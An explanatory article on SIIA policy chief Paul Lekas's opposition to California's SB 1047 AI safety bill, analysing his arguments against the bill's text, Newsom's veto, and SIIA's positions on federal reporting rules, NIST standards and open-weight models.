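# Paul Lekas and the software industry's opposition to SB 1047 and state AI bills

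## Who is Paul Lekas, and whom does he speak for?

Paul Lekas is a lawyer who heads public policy and government affairs at the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a Washington trade association for companies that make software, sell information or supply technology to schools. He publicly opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them and guard against severe harm. That August, the Los Angeles Times ran his article against the bill alongside one supporting it by Simon Last, co-founder of the software company Notion (Last and Lekas, 2024). The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

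Lekas has since argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate the development of the most capable models. But Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December.

### Career

Lekas earned a bachelor's degree in social studies and a law degree at Harvard, according to *Paul Lekas*, his entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff. He then practised law for eleven years in New York and Washington. FISD, SIIA's arm for the financial-data industry, describes that work as investigations, sensitive litigation and crisis management, much of it for Fortune 500 companies and their executives. SIIA named two of the firms where he had worked, WilmerHale and Shearman & Sterling, when it announced his hiring.

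Lekas then spent seven years in government. As a deputy general counsel at the Department of Defense, he oversaw four offices and handled matters including cybersecurity, civil liberties and the law of war. After that, he was general counsel of the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service, a temporary body that advised Congress and the President on the draft and civilian service. His last government post, and the one closest to his current work, was at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another temporary advisory body. He was its director of research and analysis and senior legal and strategy adviser, and he worked on its recommendations about international AI policy. He also advised the Biden-Harris transition on national security and foreign policy as part of its legal team. He joined SIIA in August 2021.

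Lekas therefore came to AI policy from national security, before he represented the industry. His later writing shows traces of that background. His article against SB 1047 closes with a warning that the bill would strengthen AI developers outside the United States, who do not face the same accountability rules. A former member of the AI commission's staff might well believe this, but trade associations often make the same argument, and his career doesn't show whether he was drawing on his own background or the industry's usual case.

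Lekas worked for a Democratic transition, but SIIA calls itself non-partisan and appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, along with Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, favours light regulation of AI.

Lekas was a senior vice president during the SB 1047 debate, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP gives him that title on its page *Paul Lekas*. By December 2, 2025 he was executive vice president for global public policy and government affairs, the title he used when he testified on children's online safety before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives (Lekas 2025, *Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online*). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives the same executive title on its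 speaker page, *Paul Lekas*, which lists an August 2026 event. Some conference pages still use the older title, including the ASU+GSV Summit's *Paul Lekas*, which also describes him as SIIA's in-house expert on AI.

Most of these accounts come from SIIA or from hosts of events where he spoke, and hosts usually print what a speaker sends them. The accounts are reliable for job titles and dates but much less reliable when they praise his work.

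Lekas also sits on advisory panels and task forces outside SIIA. ITIF lists roles with the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries that publishes AI principles), the Future of Privacy Forum, the R Street Institute and several groups concerned with AI in schools.

### SIIA and its members

SIIA began in 1984 as the Software Publishers Association, whose best-known campaign was against software piracy. It took its present name in 1999, when it merged with the Information Industry Association. The merger accounts for what can seem an odd mix of members. In his 2025 testimony, Lekas said SIIA's members range from start-ups to some of the world's largest corporations. They include educational and academic publishers, providers of legal and financial databases, data-analytics firms, cloud companies and "global leaders in AI models and applications".

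The number of members depends on the year and the document:

| When | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | more than 450 | SIIA's announcement of Lekas's hiring |
| July 2024 | nearly 400 | SIIA's comments to the Justice Department |
| About January 2025 | over 350 | Lekas's speaker page for the CES trade show |
| December 2025 | nearly 400 | Lekas's testimony to the House |
| August 2026 | over 375 | Lekas's speaker page at ITIF |

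SIIA had somewhat under 400 members both during the SB 1047 debate and a year and a half later, according to its *Invitation to Comment on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the testimony. That is fewer than it reported when Lekas arrived. Both documents are formal submissions to government, so they deserve more trust than a speaker page such as CES's *Paul Lekas*. The sources variously count "companies", "organizations" and "members", so small differences between their figures mean little.

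It is harder to establish which frontier AI developers belong to SIIA. The association describes its membership by category and names no AI laboratory in these submissions. An archived SIIA directory from 2008 lists Adobe and Accenture, but it predates OpenAI by seven years and doesn't show who the current members are. The phrase "global leaders in AI models" makes it very likely that at least one major developer is a member, but naming a particular one would be a guess.

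SIIA's lobbying does not show which companies are its members, because the association often supports a company without indicating that it is a member. SIIA (2025) reported in its November policy newsletter that it had joined a court brief supporting Google in a patent dispute and had issued a statement when a federal antitrust case against Meta failed. In March 2026, SIIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the Business Software Alliance (BSA) signed a joint letter to the White House that objected to treating an American company as a supply-chain risk (CCIA, 2026). The company was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

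BSA is a separate organisation that is easily confused with SIIA because they work in similar fields. Its membership is better documented on this point, since it has announced that OpenAI joined, but that isn't evidence about SIIA's membership.

SIIA's members also want different things from AI policy. A cloud company may train large models itself. A legal publisher is more likely to buy access to a model and build a research tool on it, and may be in dispute with developers over the use of its texts. Rules that made developers withhold or restrict models would therefore affect members who have never trained one. Lekas made that point in his SB 1047 article, where he predicted that Californian consumers and businesses would lose access to useful tools. He speaks for more than a few frontier laboratories, although SIIA's position on SB 1047 did align with their interests.

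The work also extends beyond AI. The same newsletter covers digital trade with Mexico and Canada, European competition rules, encryption, energy permits and a draft EU law on space.

### Whose opinion is it?

SIIA tells prospective members that it will "advocate for our members' interests" and that they can help direct its policy agenda. Lekas's official statements are therefore good evidence of what SIIA wants from lawmakers. They are weaker evidence of his private views, since he would be expected to make the association's case even if he didn't find all of it persuasive. They also don't show that every member agrees, because SIIA represents both publishers and AI developers and has reason to stay vague or silent where they differ.

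How much a document reveals about Lekas himself depends on who wrote it. The Los Angeles Times article appeared under his name, and he presumably chose its arguments and examples, although he refers in it to businesses that "my association represents". A filing such as the 2024 comments to the Justice Department states SIIA's position, and several of its policy staff may have helped write it. Coalition letters reveal even less about him, since every signer has to accept the wording, and a group may sign because it agrees with the main request while caring little about the rest.

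Lekas's position is a reason to check his descriptions of a bill against the bill's text, and the same goes for Last, whose company builds products on AI models. But it doesn't make his arguments wrong. Whether a developer can foresee the misuse of its model is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on who employs the person raising it.

### The terms of the dispute

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model on which many applications are built. Last's article uses the term for the models on which start-ups build specialised products. A frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually rely on the amount of computation used to train a model or the cost of training it. According to Last, SB 1047 would have applied only to developers of systems that cost more than $100 million to train.

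Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it, which lets them watch for abuse and cut users off. Others publish the weights, the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. Open weights therefore make it much harder to hold a developer responsible for downstream use, meaning whatever other people do with a model after release. They also make AI cheaper, which is one reason the industry defends them. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported an appeal of this kind to lawmakers in December 2026, made by BSA rather than SIIA.

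Lekas and his opponents disagree mostly about when the law should step in. Rules on development bind the company that trains a model and may require it to test for dangerous abilities before release, while use-based regulation binds whoever applies AI to a particular task, such as hiring. In his article, Lekas leans towards the second approach. He wanted lawmakers to target foreseeable harms, such as biased predictive policing, and to punish people who use AI for bad ends. He also praised state laws against intimate deepfakes. Last thought this missed the problem, pointing out that cyberattacks and biological weapons are already illegal and that the law lacked a way to prevent the harm before it happened.

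Lekas generally prefers use-based rules, but SIIA does not support every bill that contains them. The CalMatters database entry *Software & Information Industry Association* lists the group as opposed to California's AB 1018, on automated decision systems, and AB 446, on surveillance pricing. Both bills deal with applications of technology, not the training of frontier models. SIIA can consistently favour use-based regulation and still oppose particular bills, but its record is a reason not to assume that it will support a bill of this type.

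Much of the discussion at the federal level takes place through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards but does not license AI models. It housed the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. SIIA was an early member of the institute's consortium, a large group of companies, universities and nonprofits. NIST (2024) listed it as a member in February of that year, and a later NIST list includes both SIIA and OpenAI. Lekas has also backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to give the federal work a firmer basis, and Senator Young's office quoted him in support when the sponsors reintroduced the bill.

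Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can make it broad or narrow, and can set an end date. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, a 2026 law firm briefing, describes a House proposal to override state laws on AI model development for three years, with the override lapsing unless Congress renewed it. Under such a proposal, the line between development and use would also help decide which state laws survive.

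### Main public interventions

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 set much of the federal work on model safety in motion. Lekas and SIIA then took part in the debate at these points, among others:

- February 2024: SIIA joins the consortium of NIST's AI Safety Institute.
- July 15, 2024: SIIA sends the Justice Department its comments on competition in AI.
- Summer 2024: Lekas, in a statement that SIIA published, endorses several Senate AI bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act.
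- August 8, 2024: Lekas publishes his article against SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times.
- October 2024: SIIA writes to the leaders of both parties in Congress about pending AI bills, in SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024).
- December 2024: Lekas welcomes the final report of a bipartisan House task force on AI, in a statement from SIIA.
- July 2025: SIIA (2025) responds to America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy.
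- December 2, 2025: Lekas testifies in the House on children's online safety.
- March 4, 2026: SIIA signs the joint letter to the White House about Anthropic.
- August 26, 2026: Lekas takes part in an ITIF discussion of public opposition to data centres.
- October 5, 2026: SIIA leads a coalition letter on a New York City Council hearing about AI, which its fellow association published as CCIA's *SIIA Led Coalition Letter on NYC Council AI Hearing*.

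## Why did Lekas oppose SB 1047, and do his objections hold?

Lekas mainly objected that SB 1047 would hold developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee. This described the early drafts more accurately than the version the legislature passed three weeks after his article. He was right that nobody had agreed how to measure the risks of frontier models, but a law can require developers to take care before such standards exist. His prediction that companies would leave California or hold back their models remains untested because Newsom vetoed the bill.

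### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and any model likely to perform as well. The largest models of the time had used about a tenth of that. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it could still train the model but had to add safeguards, including a way to shut the model down.

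Opponents objected that nobody can test a model before it exists. A State Assembly committee accepted this objection in June and dropped the early certification, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains. Every developer over the threshold now had to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. By then, the bill also covered a newly trained model only if the computing power used to train it cost more than $100 million. Lekas was responding to roughly this version in August.

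Wiener amended the bill again on August 15, a week after the article. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed both the perjury penalty and a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. But the amendments also added a requirement that developers publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions.

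| | March 2024 | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; also large modifications of such models costing over $10 million |
| Main duty | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training, or add safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Government and industry guidance | Implement it | Consider it |
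| Shutdown | A "kill switch", with unclear reach over open-weight models | Only for models the developer controls |
| False certification | Perjury | No new criminal penalty |
| State oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board and an existing agency |

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to adopt its safety protocol before training and review it every year. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care to install safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor each year.

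SB 1047 set a high threshold for "critical harm." The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

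The attorney general would enforce these duties through civil suits. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The state could also seek damages and court orders. Last had written that the state could sue where AI caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, which made the bill sound narrower than it was. The final text allowed a penalty for a violation that injured one person or damaged property.

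### SIIA's campaign

On March 26, SIIA and seven other business groups opposed the bill in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, available as CCIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Anton van Seventer, not Lekas, signed for SIIA. The groups objected to the certification before training, the threat of perjury charges and the liability for other people's uses of a model. They wanted the state to regulate high-risk applications instead of the technology. SIIA joined a second coalition letter after amendments on April 30, and its summary again listed criminal liability among the objections.

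Lekas argued against SB 1047 under his own name on August 8. After the bill passed the Appropriations Committee the following week, he issued a statement through SIIA in which he recognised "positive changes", without specifying them, but asked lawmakers to "hit pause".

The legislature passed the bill on August 29. The next day, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics and technology companies, sent Newsom a letter asking him to veto it (SIIA, *Request for Veto of SB 1047*, 2024). No individual signed the letter, but one passage repeats Lekas's article almost word for word, so he or his staff probably helped write it.

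### Foreseeing every misuse

Lekas's main argument was that developers would have to "anticipate and mitigate every possible way that their models might be misused", which he called impossible.

Lekas had a real difficulty in mind, which the Assembly committee's analysts had also noticed. Customers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on new data. Under the June version, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune it, nearly a third of the compute needed to reach the bill's main threshold. But OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The analysts put that at about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), compared with a leaked and uncertain figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4's original training. On these figures, someone could alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much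 text as it was originally trained on. The analysts wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning.

Even so, "every possible way" was an exaggeration. The June version of the bill covered catastrophic harms, not ordinary fraud or plagiarism, and required assurance only against unreasonable risk.

The August amendments weakened Lekas's argument further. Calvin said the bill moved to a reasonable care standard because developers could not foresee every harm, which concedes much of Lekas's point. Under the new wording, a court would consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that did well on these factors could still have a defence if a criminal used its model in a way nobody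 had expected. Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, wrote that the bill would not make developers liable simply because someone misused a model downstream.

The duty wasn't new either, because California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, concluded that the amended bill mostly clarified what developers had to do to meet an existing standard, while giving the state more power to enforce it.

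The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) raised a better objection, asking whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out a catastrophic act by a third party. Under the bill's wording it could, because the bill forbade only unreasonable risk. But no court had applied that standard to a frontier model, the factors in the bill were "relevant but not conclusive", and a jury that had just heard about mass casualties might judge the developer harshly. Developers of open-weight models had the most to fear. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted this liability to users.

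That is a reasonable argument about uncertainty, but it does not show that compliance was impossible. Lekas knew that the bill had changed, yet SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association told Newsom that developers would have to "anticipate and mitigate every way that their models could be misused". They did not mention the reasonable-care standard.

### Missing standards

Lekas also argued that there were "no universally accepted technical standards" for measuring and reducing frontier risk. Wiener largely accepted that such standards were lacking. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, had raised the same problem, and in his reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener acknowledged that NIST had published only draft guidance on the misuse of foundation models.

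He disagreed about what followed, writing that if lawmakers waited for standards to become completely clear, they would "never enact any legislation at all". The bill required developers to consider best practice and official guidance as these developed, rather than setting a test that every model had to pass. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also defended this flexibility in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), saying that developers would assess their own risks and choose their own safeguards. Wiener's office, however, helped to arrange the article.

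This reply works for a duty of care, because courts can judge whether a company acted sensibly for its time without an official measurement. The bill also let them consider what comparable developers did. Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, saw this as the bill's basic design in *California's AI safety bill is under fire*. Companies would propose what reasonable care involved, and the government would hold them to it. Lin thought the industry's objections were "not frivolous" but wanted Newsom to sign the bill and let the legislature fix it afterwards.

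The lack of standards was a bigger problem for the annual audits. The bill required protocols specific enough for an outside auditor to check whether a company had followed them, but judging whether they were any good would have been much harder. Kohler and Klaus reported critics' fear that audits would tie liability to best practices that did not exist, but thought audits might help such practices develop.

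### Liability for other people's crimes

Lekas wanted the law to punish people who misuse AI. He compared restricting models because of misuse to stopping production of a prescription drug because someone took it illegally or overdosed. SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association went further in the veto request and endorsed a commentator's view that the bill treated the whole industry as "already guilty".

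Last argued the opposite, using prescription drugs as his example. Drug makers, like car and aircraft makers, have to test their products for safety, and people don't generally see this as punishment for past wrongdoing. He wanted the builders of the largest AI models to meet a similar standard.

Last uses the comparison better. American regulators do not ban a useful drug because one patient abuses it, but they do require evidence of safety before it is sold and can refuse approval. SB 1047 was milder because it did not require developers to get a government licence before releasing a model. Its duties were in addition to those under other laws, so criminals remained fully liable, and lawmakers did not have to choose between punishing them and requiring care from developers.

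The stronger part of Lekas's argument is that a developer can't supervise everyone who downloads its model, just as a drug company can't stop every overdose. But the bill partly accounted for this, because its shutdown requirement covered only models the developer controlled, and a harm counted only if the developer's model had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could have done the same damage just as easily without the model.

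Last's case for prevention is also strongest for harms on this scale, because someone planning a mass killing may not fear prison and no individual can pay for $500 million in damage. Lekas did not address this argument in his article.

### Leaving California or withholding models

Lekas predicted that companies would weigh the cost of compliance against "the value of doing business elsewhere". OpenAI made a similar claim, which Wiener called a "tired argument" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*).

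Moving its headquarters out of California would not have exempted a company from the bill. Wiener told Lofgren that the duties applied to companies doing business in the state wherever they were based, and the bill's definition of a developer does not depend on location. Last gave the same answer and added that California's supply of talent and capital would keep companies there. Wiener also said that earlier warnings of this kind, including those about the state's privacy law, had proved false, but he gave no figures.

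These replies address the risk that companies would leave California better than the risk that they would withhold models. A company could stay in San Francisco and still delay a model, keep its weights private or refuse to sell it to Californians. Lekas's warning about lost tools applies more to withholding than to relocation, but in August 2024 it could only have meant future tools, since the Assembly analysts believed that no existing model reached the threshold. A company that refused to serve California would also have given up what Wiener described as the world's fifth-largest economy.

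The companies disagreed about the burden. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) records that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, told Newsom after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. Anthropic's position is evidence against Lekas's claim that the standards were "near-impossible", but it does not show what developers of open-weight models would have done.

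Lekas's warning about foreign competitors had a similar weakness. A foreign company doing business in California would have had the same duties as an American one, although enforcing them would have been harder against a developer abroad whose model anyone could download. The veto request also contained a claim that the bill would restrict red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which required safety testing and exempted reasonable evaluation from the duties that applied before a model's wider use.

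### Federal resources

Lekas's last main argument was that frontier safety needs "massive resources that no state, even California, can muster". He preferred to build up the federal AI Safety Institute at NIST.

SB 1047 would have made developers test their own models and pay for the auditors, so the argument is weaker than it would have been against a bill that made California do the testing. The state would still have needed experts to update the compute threshold, write rules for auditors and bring difficult lawsuits, but the August amendments had already reduced its role by removing the Frontier Model Division.

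Supporters did not claim that a state was the ideal regulator. Bengio said he would prefer federal rules but thought Congress was gridlocked, and Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

Lekas had also wanted federal work to proceed "without the specter of civil and criminal liability". The amendments addressed his objection to criminal liability, and neither his late-August statement nor the veto request mentioned it. They also addressed the coalition's objection to a new regulatory division, while the June changes had already dealt with the certification before training. The bill still included civil liability, and Lekas still objected to state action.

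### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it applied strict rules to even basic functions if a large model performed them.

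Newsom's complaint about context is close to Lekas's preference for rules aimed at particular uses. Newsom also pointed to the AI Safety Institute's work and wanted regulation to rest on evidence. But Lekas had not raised the problem of small models in his article or his late-August statement. It appears in the March coalition letter that SIIA signed, but not in the veto request. The argument is also awkward for the industry, because one way to fix the problem would be to regulate more models.

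Newsom did not adopt Lekas's other main arguments, which were that compliance was impossible, that developers should not be liable for misuse and that companies would leave. Although he thought SB 1047 was the wrong bill, he did not share Lekas's view that California was the wrong place to oversee frontier models. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

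This evidence doesn't show that SIIA persuaded Newsom on the points where he and Lekas agreed. Newsom had heard similar arguments from many people with more influence over him. CCIA (2024) named eight California Democrats in Congress who asked him for a veto, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, also opposed the bill. So did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), and a separate coalition whose letter the Chamber of Progress published with *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned", as SIIA had, but Pelosi and the California Chamber of Commerce had used the same phrase before either of them, so the shared wording doesn't show SIIA's influence either.

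## What federal oversight of AI models has he accepted?

Lekas has accepted federal oversight that gathers information about AI models, tests them or sets standards for them. In October 2024, he commented on a proposed rule that would have made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. He asked for changes but did not oppose the rule, although it used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. SIIA has been much less willing to accept federal limits on who can receive AI technology. It opposed export licences for AI models and joined a letter against caps on chip exports, so it objects to some federal regulation as well as state regulation.

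### Biden's executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect safety information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, seriously dangerous tasks such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

Lekas responded the same day in a statement for SIIA, which was "pleased with much of" the order. He thought the order could be a model for other democracies and a guide for Congress. He welcomed its call for a federal privacy law, its support for tracing the origin of digital content, and its pilot programme to widen access to AI research resources.

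He objected mainly to the duties on developers. He liked the order's focus on risks to national security, the economy and public health, but wrote that its requirements were "not well calibrated to those risks" and would impede innovation. He did not say which requirements he meant or suggest replacements.

Lekas also objected to giving the Department of Homeland Security the lead in evaluating AI in schools, which the government treats as critical infrastructure. He wanted the Department of Education to be involved at least. He also criticised the order for directing the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, to focus on AI markets, because he thought this would undermine American technological leadership. Both complaints mattered to his association, whose members include school suppliers and large technology companies, but they had little to do with dangerous models.

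### The reporting rule

Commerce's plan for collecting the safety information appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The rule would have applied to American companies that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have covered companies with computing clusters that had fast internal networks and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

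Each quarter, these companies would have notified the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS would then have sent them questions about their training plans, their cybersecurity, who held the model's weights and the results of red-team tests. The companies would have had 30 days to answer. The rule did not give BIS the power to block a model's release.

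Lekas and his colleague Bethany Abbate signed the association's response, SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), on October 11. They did not dispute the compute threshold or the department's authority to demand reports. They mostly wanted the process to be lighter and more secure:

| Subject | Commerce's proposal | SIIA's request |
|---|---|---|
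| Frequency | Every quarter | Once or twice a year |
| Delivery | Notices by email | A more secure method, possibly modelled on an existing federal portal |
| Confidentiality | Protection under the Defense Production Act | Details of the safeguards, including whether public-records requests could reach the data |
| Questions | Training, security, weights, test results and other safety matters | Only what national security requires, with room for explanations |
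| Counting compute | Total operations, with a combined multiplication and addition counted as two | The method agreed by members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group |

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that up to 15 companies met the thresholds. From these figures, SIIA calculated about 333 hours a year for each company, or 83 hours per quarterly report. Lekas and Abbate called this an underestimate, citing their members' experience, but gave no figure of their own, so BIS could not check the claim. Some members may have known how much work was involved, because BIS had already sent developers a mandatory survey that January.

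The figure of 333 hours is also based on all 15 companies reporting. If only five did, the same total would be 1,000 hours each, or about half a year's work for one full-time employee. That is still a small amount of work for a company training a model of this size. Lekas and Abbate also worried about the burden on start-ups, but BIS expected the rule to apply only to "well-resourced technology companies".

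Less frequent notices would have saved developers some work but given the government older information. Each notice had to cover plans for the next six months, so BIS could still have learned of most training runs in advance from two notices a year. With one notice a year, BIS might have learned of a model only after its developer had trained and released it, unless each notice also covered a longer period.

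SIIA's security requests were stronger. Under the draft, companies would have to email their notices, and SIIA pointed out that someone who broke into an inbox could find both an encrypted attachment and its password. Its request for a common method of counting compute also made sense, because two companies could otherwise report different totals for similar training runs.

Some of the other requests would have changed what the government learned. SIIA wanted the questions to focus on whether a developer had the right safeguards, not on whether it would "pause" development or deployment. It also wanted them to reflect that outside evaluators usually can't decide whether a model is fit for release. That may be true of evaluators, but officials would still have good reason to ask when a company would stop, because they couldn't learn that from a list of its safeguards.

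Lekas responded much more mildly to this rule than to SB 1047, but the rule required only reports, while SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of care. His comments therefore show that he could accept mandatory federal reporting, but not that he would have accepted SB 1047's duties if Congress had imposed them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, by the law firm Lewis Brisbois. The Commerce Department had proposed the reporting rule to carry out that order, so the proposal lost its main purpose, though it is unclear whether the department formally withdrew it. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order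 creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

### NIST and voluntary standards

Lekas has consistently wanted a larger role for NIST. Its January 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. In April 2024, NIST published a draft supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In comments he signed that June, SIIA's *Request for Comments on Draft Documents Responsive to NIST’s Assignments* (2024), Lekas called the draft "a strong foundation" but asked for substantial changes.

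The draft labelled more than 315 actions "foundational", meaning organisations should treat them as a minimum. Lekas argued that no single list this long could suit every company and system. A business that buys a model often can't document the data its developer used, and the developer can't always monitor the buyer's customers. He wanted NIST to assign actions to particular kinds of company and adjust them to the risk of each system. An appendix listed more than 50 items for revision.

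One of those items asked organisations to share data so that others could reproduce their results, which Lekas thought could expose trade secrets and create security risks. He also wanted NIST to present outside audits as suggestions rather than "must have" actions, because auditors had no standard tools or methods. He was similarly concerned that NIST might endorse an imperfect technique for labelling AI-generated content before better ones were ready.

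Voluntary guidance is worth arguing over because other authorities can give it legal force, as the first version of SB 1047 would have done. A court may also look at accepted practice when it decides whether a company has been careless. A "foundational" label could therefore have consequences that NIST did not intend.

Lekas also supported giving NIST the means to develop better tests. In a 2024 statement, he said its AI Safety Institute would be the "cornerstone for advancing the science of AI safety" (SIIA). He backed the VET AI Act, a bill directing NIST to write specifications and guidelines for AI, and described such measures as "pragmatic guardrails", according to SIIA. This fits his objections to audits and to SB 1047, which he based partly on the lack of agreed standards.

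In October 2024, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI made the institute the government's main contact with companies on the safety of frontier models. Lekas welcomed this in a statement for SIIA, saying the function "should reside in the federal government". He wanted the institute to have the "necessary resources and authorities". That month, SIIA (2024) also urged Congress to authorise a federal body to deal with frontier developers and coordinate guidance from national security agencies.

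SIIA kept up this campaign after Trump took office. In March 2025, it led a coalition letter urging Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve NIST's role in AI (SIIA, 2025). The signers included CCIA and two groups that campaign for stronger AI safeguards, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Policy. The coalition proposed a "reshaped approach" that would tie NIST's expertise to security and economic goals. Three months later, the institute became CAISI, a name that no longer includes "safety."

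Lekas also changed his emphasis. In a February 2026 endorsement (Senator Young's office, *Future of AI Innovation*, 2026), he presented CAISI mainly as a way to maintain American leadership, assess national security risks and promote trusted American technology abroad. But he still wanted the government to test models and develop benchmarks, and he complained that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart. That June, the House science committee considered a bill to authorise CAISI, and its chairman, Brian Babin, said adequate funding was "important" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

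The main objection to this approach is that voluntary standards bind no one, and more money would not change that. A developer that falls behind its competitors can skip a recommended test without penalty, and the least careful company has the least reason to take part. SIIA has said that NIST's work is already "raising the bar", pointing to developers' growing efforts to reduce risks before release. But the evidence it cited was a White House announcement of voluntary commitments, which doesn't show whether companies kept their promises.

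Voluntary standards can still influence behaviour when customers write them into contracts, and lawmakers can base later legislation on them. A draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would go further. According to the law firm Haug Partners, it would give CAISI the power to make rules and would require large frontier developers to publish and implement plans for catastrophic risks. In his statements on the 2024 memorandum and the 2026 bill, Lekas asked for "authorities" without saying whether they should include rulemaking power.

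### Open-weight models

Biden's order also called for advice on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, invited comments, and SIIA replied in March 2024 with its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment*. Lekas did not sign this filing, but he cited it at length in his comments to NIST.

SIIA argued that openness is a gradient. At one end, the developer keeps everything private. Further along, it may let customers use the model through its servers, then let them fine-tune it there, then release the weights. At the far end, it publishes the weights, training data and code without restrictions. A developer can also release these parts in stages or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, although a licence won't stop someone willing to break it.

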